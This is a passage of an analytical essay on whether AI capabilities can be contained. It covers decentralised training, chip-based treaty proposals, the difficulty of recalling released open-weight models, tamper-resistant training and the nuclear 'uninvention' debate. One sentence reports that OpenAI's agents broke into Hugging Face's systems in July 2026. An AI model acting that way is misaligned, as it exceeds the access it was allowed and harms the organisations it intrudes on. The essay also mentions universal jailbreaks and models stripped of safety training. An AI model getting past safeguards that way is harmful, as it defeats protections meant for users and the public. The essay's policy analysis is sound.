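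However, Epoch AI found that the compute in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that organisers can find enough machines. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 100 days would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The compression also wastes some compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as many operations as a data centre to get the same result, and it expects that decentralised training will not catch up this decade.

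Later stages of training may spread more easily. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating attempts at problems, and the machines doing it need to communicate much less. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. Volunteers therefore face a much lower barrier when they start from published weights than when they start from nothing.

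Decentralised training doesn't always make a model's weights public. Pluralis splits its model between participants so that nobody holds all of it, and proposes a method for keeping it split after training. If this works, volunteers could collectively own a model that none of them can copy. Covenant's organisers, by contrast, published their model's weights for anyone to download.

### Building nonproliferation on chips

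Several proposals treat the barrier to training as strong enough to build policy on. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep chips and weights from rogue actors, also expect rival powers to deter one another. If one state sought sole control of advanced AI, others could sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on its data centres. This depends on rivals being able to find the data centres, so it does nothing about a person with a downloaded model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency and a chip agreement modelled on their nuclear counterparts, but argues that governments needn't commit to either soon because stronger export controls would keep the option open.

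The most detailed plan comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt AI development before it produces systems far more capable than people. Member states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also find existing chips, track new ones, and allow clusters of more than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities.

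Scher and colleagues deliberately aim their controls at training. They argue that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well, which would be far more invasive. They also want to restrict research on better training methods, a step they call regrettable. A rough calculation shows why they think it necessary. Sixteen H100s, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, perform about 8 × 10²² operations in 100 days at 30% of their rated speed. Training DeepSeek R1 took about 48 times as many. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then after about three and a half years such a cluster could train a model as good as R1 in 100 days. At Epoch AI's central guess of tenfold a year, it could do so after less than two years. Without limits on research,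 Scher and colleagues warn, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research, which would make enforcement possible. But research needs fewer chips than training, and ideas are hard to inspect. They concede that governments currently lack the will for such an agreement, and that progress could undermine it if governments wait too long.

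### The case against the comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is infeasible because the knowledge is already widespread and states and rich organisations can easily afford to train models. Malicious actors can ignore licences, and monitoring data centres becomes less effective as training gets cheaper, so governments would have to impose ever harsher measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that limiting AI to a few developers creates risks. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in it affects them all, and a single leak of its weights would defeat a policy that had neglected other defences.

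In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they say that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They argue that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, because adversaries match the frontier that quickly. They add that the nuclear regime didn't need rebuilding every few years, whereas each new digital technology would need new restrictions.

This is true of running a finished model but not of making one. The rivals that match the frontier within months are companies with thousands of chips, which shows only that several organisations have got past the bottleneck. The price is still significant when one developer spends nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about falling costs is stronger, but it applies to matching what the frontier could do a year or two ago. Their argument about brittleness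 is the hardest for supporters of nonproliferation to answer, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with uranium.

Klyman and Piliero accept that chips are a point of control but expect it to be nearly impossible to stop a finished model from spreading. They would prefer that states agree on rules of conduct, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to prevent naval incidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, argues that critics of the comparison overlook several uses that don't require the two technologies to be alike. For example, an arms-control negotiator can learn from how inspectors gained access to nuclear plants even if chips are nothing like uranium.

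The argument that control can at most delay the spread of AI rests on a third premise, that no scarce input blocks AI as enrichment blocks the bomb. This premise is false today for training a new frontier model, and it will stay false while decentralised training remains a thousand times smaller than frontier training. It is true for running one copy of a model. Running thousands of copies requires a data centre, so there the premise is false in principle, but in practice a customer can rent one cheaply unless the cloud company checks.

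Many countries that could enrich uranium for weapons have chosen not to, and those with bombs don't give them to others. By contrast, several of the companies that can train a model near the frontier publish the weights within months. The need for chips therefore limits how many organisations can make such a model, but everyone else's access depends on whichever of those organisations is most willing to release its weights.

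## Whether a released model can be taken back

In April 2025 OpenAI took about 24 hours to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one. It could do this because every copy ran on servers it controlled. To take back an open-weight model, a developer would have to remove the original download, delete the copies other people hold, disable any that remain, and stop the use of models others have built from it. Developers remove the original download fairly often, but nobody appears to have managed the rest for a model that many people wanted.

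### Closing the original source

Deleting a model's download page takes minutes but doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

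Microsoft published VibeVoice, a program that generates speech, on 25 August 2025. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) says the company removed the code on 5 September after finding that people had used the program in ways Microsoft hadn't intended. But a user had uploaded a copy of the largest version the day before, according to *vibevoice-models*, a collection of copies on Hugging Face.

A rough calculation shows why a few hours can be enough. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 3 million downloads a month, or roughly 4,000 an hour. If one downloader in a thousand would upload the model again after a withdrawal, the chance that at least one copy reappears after a single hour of downloads is

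1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Many downloads are repeats by the same people or programs, but even if nine in ten were, a full day of downloads would almost certainly create a new copy.

These models made the news because people wanted them. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, found that more than half of the site's 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads each. Most withdrawn models probably disappear, but one with dangerous frontier abilities would attract far more interest.

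### Removing copies held by others

A developer can ask websites that host copies of its model to delete them. Meta tried this in 2023 after LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, leaked. On 24 February it offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a week later somebody posted a link to all the files on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which downloaders' computers pass pieces of a file to each other, so there is no central host to ask for removal.

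Meta could still approach the companies that hosted other copies or links. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository, and GitHub applied it to that repository and all of its derived copies, 403 in total. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee osanseviero announced a similar request and invited both sides to discuss it in public. These requests did not affect the BitTorrent copies. In June two US senators asked Meta what it had done to limit the damage, including any takedown notices it had sent. They concluded in their letter, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), that models like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors" once released.

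The *International AI Safety Report* considers such removals a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. But removal may not stop casual users either. Runway, an AI company, deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, eight months after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION, the dataset used to train it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION's makers withdrew the dataset at once and later published a cleaned version, while the model stayed online. Runway deleted the model days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still available, and described the deletion as the planned retirement of old research models.

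Copies soon appeared on the same site. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file identical to the one Runway removed. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user, aki0327, complained that the old address no longer worked, and somebody recommended another repository with the same content. Among models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, two that appear to be these copies ranked second and fifth by downloads. Together they accounted for 3.5% of downloads, more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most popular single model. Some of those downloads probably came from software that fetches the model automatically, but the 2022 model was still one of the most downloaded on the site after Runway withdrew it.

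Runway was in a weaker legal position than Meta. Meta had licensed LLaMA only to approved researchers, so it could treat other copies as copyright infringement, whereas Stable Diffusion's licence lets anyone pass the model on. VibeVoice's MIT licence does too, and it has no clause for withdrawing that permission. A developer can release its next model under stricter terms, but people who already have the old one keep their rights to it. Meta's later Llama licences require users to delete the model if Meta ends their licence for breaking the rules. To enforce this, Meta would have to find the rule-breakers and sue any who refused to delete it.

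Pressure on a host can also move models to another site. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Users had made pornography with these models without the consent of the people depicted. Users organised an archive, and by July more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

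### Disabling copies that still exist

A developer can't switch off a downloaded model, because running it doesn't require contact with the developer. Stable Diffusion's licence gives the licensor a right to restrict use remotely and obliges users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but the licensor has no technical means of restricting use on somebody else's computer. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that a developer can't limit how much people use such a model or restore its safeguards.

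Developers could in principle encrypt the weights and make each computer request a key before running the model, but anyone able to run it on an ordinary computer could save the decrypted weights. Special chips can protect the key, but then people could use the model only with the developer's permission, so it would no longer be open-weight.

Only someone who controls the machine a released model runs on can disable that copy. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server, and police can seize a computer if they know where it is. The developer can publish a corrected version, but if people don't adopt it, a flaw in a popular model remains in everything built on it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that this could make many applications fail in the same way at once.

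Closed models also have weaknesses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests that Far.ai, a nonprofit, ran on two closed models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. The testers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards. But xAI and Google can patch their models for every user.

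### Stopping the model's descendants

People who download a model often make new models from it. They compress it to fit a home computer, train it further for a particular purpose, merge it with other models, or use its answers to train a different one. A full recall would also have to cover these new models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* gives some idea of how many copies and descendants of released models exist. It covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, counting at most one download per user per model per day. Half of these downloads were of the 2,875 models that ever ranked among a week's 200 most downloaded, an average of about 380,000 each. The number of surviving copies is unknown, because people delete files and some software repeatedly downloads models that nobody uses. The study also leaves out models that had disappeared before its data collection.

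Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models received over 22% of recent downloads. Among popular models, the share of downloads going to quantized versions rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Many people therefore never visit the developer's own page. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the security company 10a Labs, examines versions whose makers deliberately removed the safety training. It reports that others had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, so removing the original left the copies in place.

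A hosting site could try to block a withdrawn model by comparing each new file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the withdrawn file's hash. That would catch Comfy-Org's identical copy of Stable Diffusion. But any change to a file changes its hash, so the check would miss the version on the same page that stores the weights in fewer bits, even though the two models behave almost identically. Researchers are working on ways to recognise a model's relatives from the weights themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates these methods as useful but possible to evade with some effort, and says the main obstacle is getting distribution sites to adopt them.

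Comparing weights doesn't reveal distillation either. DeepSeek made its distilled Qwen models by training Alibaba's weights further on R1's answers, so a comparison would trace them to Alibaba and not to R1. Distillation also limits the recall of closed models, because withdrawing one doesn't affect student models already trained on its outputs.

The makers of a model built from a released one can shut it down if they run it themselves. According to the senators' letter, Stanford took down Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA, shortly after release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The shutdown did not affect existing copies of LLaMA.

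### Why AISI calls the risk irreversible

AISI argues that openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse, because the developer permanently loses control of the model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control who has access, and withdraw the model, but only because it controls the machines that run it. Once the weights are published, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, pass the model on, and run it where nobody can monitor it.

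| Power of a closed developer | What remains after open release |
|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | Cloud companies can monitor their own customers, but nobody can monitor private machines |
| Improve the safeguards | The developer can offer a new version, which users may ignore |
| Control access | A hosting site can refuse a download, but other sources may not |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can delete its own page |

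The table shows that some control survives, mostly in the hands of other companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *We are now the AI Security Institute* describes access controls and later fixes as "largely infeasible" once weights are public. That is more cautious and more accurate than saying all control is lost, though little control remains over someone with a private copy.

The argument also applies only to models that are dangerous enough. Mishcon de Reya treats whether today's models are that dangerous as a separate question, on which public evidence is incomplete. AISI itself counts permanence among the benefits of open models, because users get a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. This permanence lets a company safely build a product on such a model, but it also means that nobody can take the model away from a criminal.

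Z.ai publishes its models but accepts that release is irreversible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes release as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. A developer that is unsure about a model's dangers therefore keeps more options by waiting.

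The risk from a released model may shrink as its copies become outdated. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can speed this up by replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one. But an old model keeps all its original abilities, and the popularity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that people may go on using it for years. How much an old ability matters depends on the defences against it. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less useful to attackers as companies fix those flaws, but dangerous knowledge about biology may stay useful for much longer.

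Another objection is that closing the main source greatly reduces use even if copies survive, because most people use that source. The Hugging Face data can't confirm or rule this out, because they show that copies of Stable Diffusion attracted many users but not how many people gave up when the original page disappeared.

Governments could require hosting companies to take down dangerous models even when the licence allows copying. Hugging Face is the main platform for sharing models, and GitHub's response to Meta shows that a single notice can lead a host to remove hundreds of repositories. But such a law wouldn't bind hosts in other countries or stop people from sharing models over BitTorrent. According to The Next Web in August 2026, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly didn't cover open ones.

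A recall through hosting companies would also affect law-abiding users first. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. If Z.ai had recalled the model a week earlier, Hugging Face would have lost a defensive tool by complying, while criminals would have kept their copies.

The largest models need servers, which authorities might be able to find. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore argues that the danger from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Z.ai has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but memory requirements support it for individuals, since almost nobody has enough memory at home for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The argument is weaker for organisations, because V4 Pro's weights fit on 11 H100 chips, fewer than the 16 that even the strict treaty proposed by Scher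 and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. The hardware barrier is also temporary, because smaller models that can do the same work tend to follow.

### Safeguards built in before release

A developer can't add safeguards to copies it doesn't control, so it has to build them in before release. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Researchers are therefore trying to make models that lack dangerous abilities and are hard to train to acquire them.

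One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of a model's pre-training data and then tested how well the model resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant as models with protections added after training. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the *Deep Ignorance* research, says the filtering did not significantly reduce the model's performance.

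Filters make mistakes and can remove useful material. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering is probably better suited to specialised facts than to hacking, which depends on ordinary programming skill that developers want their models to have.

In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* disputed the main result. It argued that the measured resistance came from how the team had represented the model mathematically, and that filtering may add little or no resistance. The disagreement is about how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge, not about whether a filtered model lacks it at first.

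Another approach is to train a finished model so that later training can't easily restore an ability its developer has suppressed. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can quickly undo current methods, and the Singapore Consensus reports that the best ones resist tampering only briefly. The methods are difficult to compare because studies use different attacks and measures, so *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering.

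Developers can test what a modified version of a model could do before they release it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by deliberately training versions for harmful purposes, and reported that they didn't reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test. The test doesn't prevent harmful modification after release, but it can help the developer decide whether to release the model.

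Microsoft built two safeguards into VibeVoice's output, an audible notice and a hidden watermark, to identify the speech as AI-generated. The copies listed in *vibevoice-models* keep both, but people who have the weights can remove such markings by modifying the model.

Neither filtering nor tamper-resistant training can recall a model that is already public, because filtering determines what a new model learns and tamper-resistant training changes the weights before release. If a developer replaced an unfiltered model with a filtered one, anyone who wanted the missing ability could keep using the old version or switch to another company's model that has it. These safeguards therefore limit future spread only if every developer of comparable open models adopts them.

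## Whether a technology can be forgotten

Nobody can collect every copy of a released model, but building new models takes skilled people, who forget, retire and die. A technology might therefore be lost even if its documents survive. The most complete argument for this is about nuclear weapons.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. Defence experts often say that this is impossible.

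1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, the practised skill that documents can't pass on.
2. This skill exists only in the people who practise it. Newcomers learn it by working alongside them or through long trial and error.
3. If designers stop working and train no successors, the skill dies with them.
4. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, a state that wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent it, because copying the documents wouldn't be enough.

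In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists accept that textbook knowledge of physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Steps 2 and 3 almost follow from the definition of tacit knowledge, so most of the dispute is about how much of bomb-making is tacit skill.

### The evidence from the weapons programmes

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the argument with its evidence, starting with how badly the bomb's first designers misjudged the job. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that putting a bomb together would be easy once somebody had made the plutonium. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years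 later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

Later programmes also struggled, even with help.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help with bomb design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Early British research |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description of the American bomb from a spy, Klaus Fuchs |
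| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little, though Soviet experts helped with other parts of the programme |

Britain and the Soviet Union both set out to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people and had to justify the number, but he ended up needing many times more. British planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 it employed more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on the weapon itself.

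These durations are weak evidence about design skill, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and the countries differed in how much money and urgency they brought to the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit both points. They also note that the first tests abroad all seem to have worked, which they count against the strongest form of their view.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better test because it could draw on the country's existing stock of nuclear material. Its staff had access to all the Los Alamos documents, but few staff members had ever designed a weapon. It opened in September 1952, and its first two tests failed the following spring. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the first success came in March 1955. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so some of these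 failures came from trying untested ideas.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of the American laboratories. The designers said that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. They estimated that the country had only about 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapon design and given up. They used computer programs of up to a million lines, but thought a forecast "pretty good" if the explosion's yield was within 25% of it.

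The designers had a reason to stress their own judgement, since many were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. But the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that tacit skill mattered. None of the laboratories' computer specialists argued that the programs were enough, though they might have been expected to, and some gave good reasons to think they weren't. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons, and a simple, heavy bomb leaves more room for error.

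Hydrogen bombs seem to depend less on tacit skill. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France was slower, taking eight.

### Novices with a library

In May 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might get the bomb next, to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Frank (1967) reports in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* that two young physicists with no weapons experience started part-time, and a third joined in 1965. They could send written questions to the laboratory's staff, who stood in for the technicians and computing teams a real country would have, but they never saw secret documents. By December 1966 they had a final design, after about three person-years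 of work.

The participants in the Nth Country Experiment later learned that the bomb they designed would have been as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment*, takes the experiment's report to mean that essentially no secrets were left in weapon design. The Nuclear Museum is more cautious because the government has blacked out so much of the report that outsiders can't tell whether the design would have worked.

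The experiment is strong evidence that people can design a basic bomb without an apprenticeship. It is much weaker evidence that they could make one, because nobody had to cast, machine or assemble anything, and those tasks gave Los Alamos and its successors the most trouble. Senior weapons scientists also answered the novices' questions, and may have passed on some tacit skill through their answers despite the rules against hints.

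The novices named two advantages they had over Los Alamos: the large literature published since 1945 and the knowledge that a bomb could be built. The second would remain however much else was forgotten. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this and give examples of how such knowledge encouraged other countries. Stalin's government turned a modest research effort into a top priority after Hiroshima, and the British test of 1952 helped convince the French that they could build a bomb too. Such knowledge also saves money. The Soviet team could concentrate on plutonium at first because it knew that a plutonium bomb had worked.

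They also concede that related industries preserve some of the skill, since reactor engineers handle nuclear materials and makers of conventional weapons shape explosions. Another concession is that a group willing to settle for a crude device might avoid much of the work that earlier programmes did, if it could buy the nuclear material. Nobody is known to have tried this, and weapons experts disagree about whether it would succeed.

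*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Dennis in a CIA journal, concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. This fits the historical record better than the idea that a technology can be uninvented, because states eventually succeeded without experienced help.

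In *Revisiting the "Uninvention" Hypothesis*, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, revises the theory by treating tacit knowledge as part of people's dealings with their tools, colleagues and problems. On this view, which he calls transactional, skill changes when the work changes, and the end of one practice need not mean a steady loss of skill. This fits what happened after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes the remaining designers moving to simulated tests and training young scientists to maintain weapons they can't explode.

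The new skill may not fully replace the old one, though. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, designers came to trust their computer programs more, especially as experienced colleagues left. After the pause, a test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank but no longer knew how to make it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The production problems cost $69 million and delayed the refurbished warheads by at least a year.

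Engineers rebuilt the process from the surviving records, but the new material still wasn't right. According to a later account from Los Alamos, one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the modern process removed. The impurity was essential, but the original workers hadn't known that, so interviewing all of them might not have helped. MacKenzie and Spinardi had quoted weapons scientists warning that new batches of a material can differ slightly from old ones and that "improved" parts can fail in unexpected ways.

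Fogbank shows that even a rich state with a continuous weapons programme can lose part of a technology in less than 20 years. The case is poor evidence that a whole technology can disappear, because the United States still had warheads containing the old material, along with laboratories and plenty of money, and it solved the problem within several years.

### Trying to take back an idea

Governments have also tried to withdraw explicit knowledge. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article in which Howard Morland conjectured how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy went to court in March and won an order blocking publication. It dropped the case in September, after a newspaper had printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article that autumn.

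The lawsuit made matters worse for the government by drawing attention to the article and, in MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, in effect officially confirming some of Morland's guesses. It also made collecting information about the bomb a cause for civil libertarians. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a mistakenly declassified weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. By the late 1980s there was an illustrated coffee-table book on bomb design.

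The order did hold for about six months, and no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. With AI too, a court can delay publication while only a few people have the information, and publishing an idea doesn't give readers the skill to use it. Published model weights are different, because people who download them can use them without understanding how they work.

### What AI could lose

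This argument was about nuclear weapons, so applying it to AI is an inference. Some of the know-how for training models is in papers and code, which, like Morland's article, cannot be taken back. But the practised skill of keeping a very large training run going could fade.

Losing know-how would matter less for AI than for nuclear weapons because model weights don't wear out. Warheads age, and skilled staff have to inspect them and replace their parts, so a state that loses those staff eventually loses confidence in its weapons too. If people forgot how to train AI models, they couldn't make new ones, but existing models would work as well in 30 years as they do today, provided that somebody copied the files to new disks and had software that could run them.

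AI can also store skill in a form that people can copy. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Neural networks have partly overcome this barrier, because training can give a model abilities that nobody could have written down as rules. Dennis describes an older method, which is to build skill into equipment. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Free software has done something similar for training small models. If models also learn to manage large training runs, their weights will preserve that skill even if every engineer retires.

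GPT-2 became hundreds of times cheaper to replicate in under seven years, which also suggests that an old capability gets easier to recreate as long as the field around it stays active. Forgetting how to train one kind of model would therefore require most of AI research to stop.

A ban meant to make people forget how to train frontier models would have to cover more than frontier training, because smaller runs teach many of the same methods. Universities would also have to stop teaching those methods. Supercomputing centres and cloud companies would still employ people who keep thousands of chips working together, which would preserve some of the skills, much as nuclear power stations preserve some weapons skills. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would also restrict research, but to prevent new methods. They don't count on people forgetting old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think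 the knowledge is already too widespread for nonproliferation to work.

A rough calculation shows how long a complete stop would have to last. Suppose that 5,000 people, near the low end of Scher and colleagues' estimate of the research workforce, could help to run training at the frontier, and that the number whose skill is still good halves every h years after all training stops. Then N people are left after

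h × log₂(5,000 ÷ N) years.

The table gives the time until only four people are left, which is Cottier's figure for the number needed to replicate GPT-3 on a generous budget. Today's frontier models surely need more, so the table also gives the time until only 100 are left.

| Number with usable skill halves every | Time until 100 are left | Time until 4 are left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11 years | 21 years |
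| 5 years | 28 years | 51 years |

The halving times are guesses, and nobody has measured how fast this skill fades. It may fade quickly because methods change quickly, but they would stop changing if all training stopped. Either way, forgetting would take decades, and a single secret programme that kept a few dozen people in practice would start that period over.

Even then, if two earlier cases are a guide, a laboratory restarting after a 30-year stop, with the old papers, code and enough chips, might need only a few years to get back to today's frontier. DeepSeek took about 18 months from its founding to match o1-preview on several benchmarks, and Livermore took two and a half years from its opening to a successful nuclear test.

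Relearning how to make chips could take much longer. The work requires practised skill in factories that only a few companies run, and a break in production could cause many losses of know-how like Fogbank. Existing chips, unlike the weights, would also wear out during a 30-year stop. But the factories that make advanced AI chips also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, so workers would lose these skills only if governments also shut down much of the electronics industry.

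*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed, so disarmament has to make rebuilding harder and make states less likely to want it. A lasting halt to frontier training would depend on the same two things. Lost skill would add a few years to any restart, but for the decades before that, the halt would last only as long as governments and companies wanted it to.

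## What can be gained by delay

Nobody can take back a released model, but developers and governments can still influence how long closed models have an ability before an open model matches it. AISI calls this interval preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use it to act before the same abilities may become available without the same safeguards. Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly defenders work.

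### Can defenders finish in time?

Defenders have to get access to the closed model, use it to find weaknesses, and install the repairs wherever the weak software runs.

time to spare = lag − (access + finding + installing)

If the result is negative, its size is how long some defenders remain exposed after attackers get a capable open model. The calculation is slightly pessimistic because a company can install its first repairs while still looking for more flaws.

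Firefox is close to the best case for delay. Its maker, Mozilla, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150, released that month, fixed 271 flaws that the model had helped to find. Most people's browsers then update automatically.

Repairs reach other computers much more slowly. Microsoft published a fix for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, spread through that flaw on 12 May, 59 days later, and disrupted hospitals across England. NotPetya used the same flaw on 27 June, 105 days after the fix, when many machines were still unrepaired.

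The table applies the sum, in months, to three kinds of defender. Only the four-month and seven-month lags are measured, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Defender | Access | Finding | Installing | To spare, 4-month lag | To spare, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker with early access | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +2.5 | +5.5 |
| Company that waits for a public service | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | +1 |
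| Hospital with old equipment | 2 | 1 | 12 | −11 | −8 |

An extra month of lag shortens the hospital's exposure by a month. It doesn't help the browser maker, which had already finished its repairs, but it could let the company in the middle finish its repairs before attackers arrive.

The lag for Mythos Preview's hacking ability was near the short end. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's own comparison of the two models on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Under the table's assumptions, the company that waited for public access would have been more than a month late.

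Defenders also have to repeat the search whenever a stronger model appears. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialised security model found another 81 serious flaws in November, after Mozilla had hardened Firefox with several generations of AI models. Mozilla hopes that flaws will eventually run out, because defenders can now find cheaply what only expensive experts could find before. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write repairs and get them to users quickly.

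### When a repair reveals the flaw

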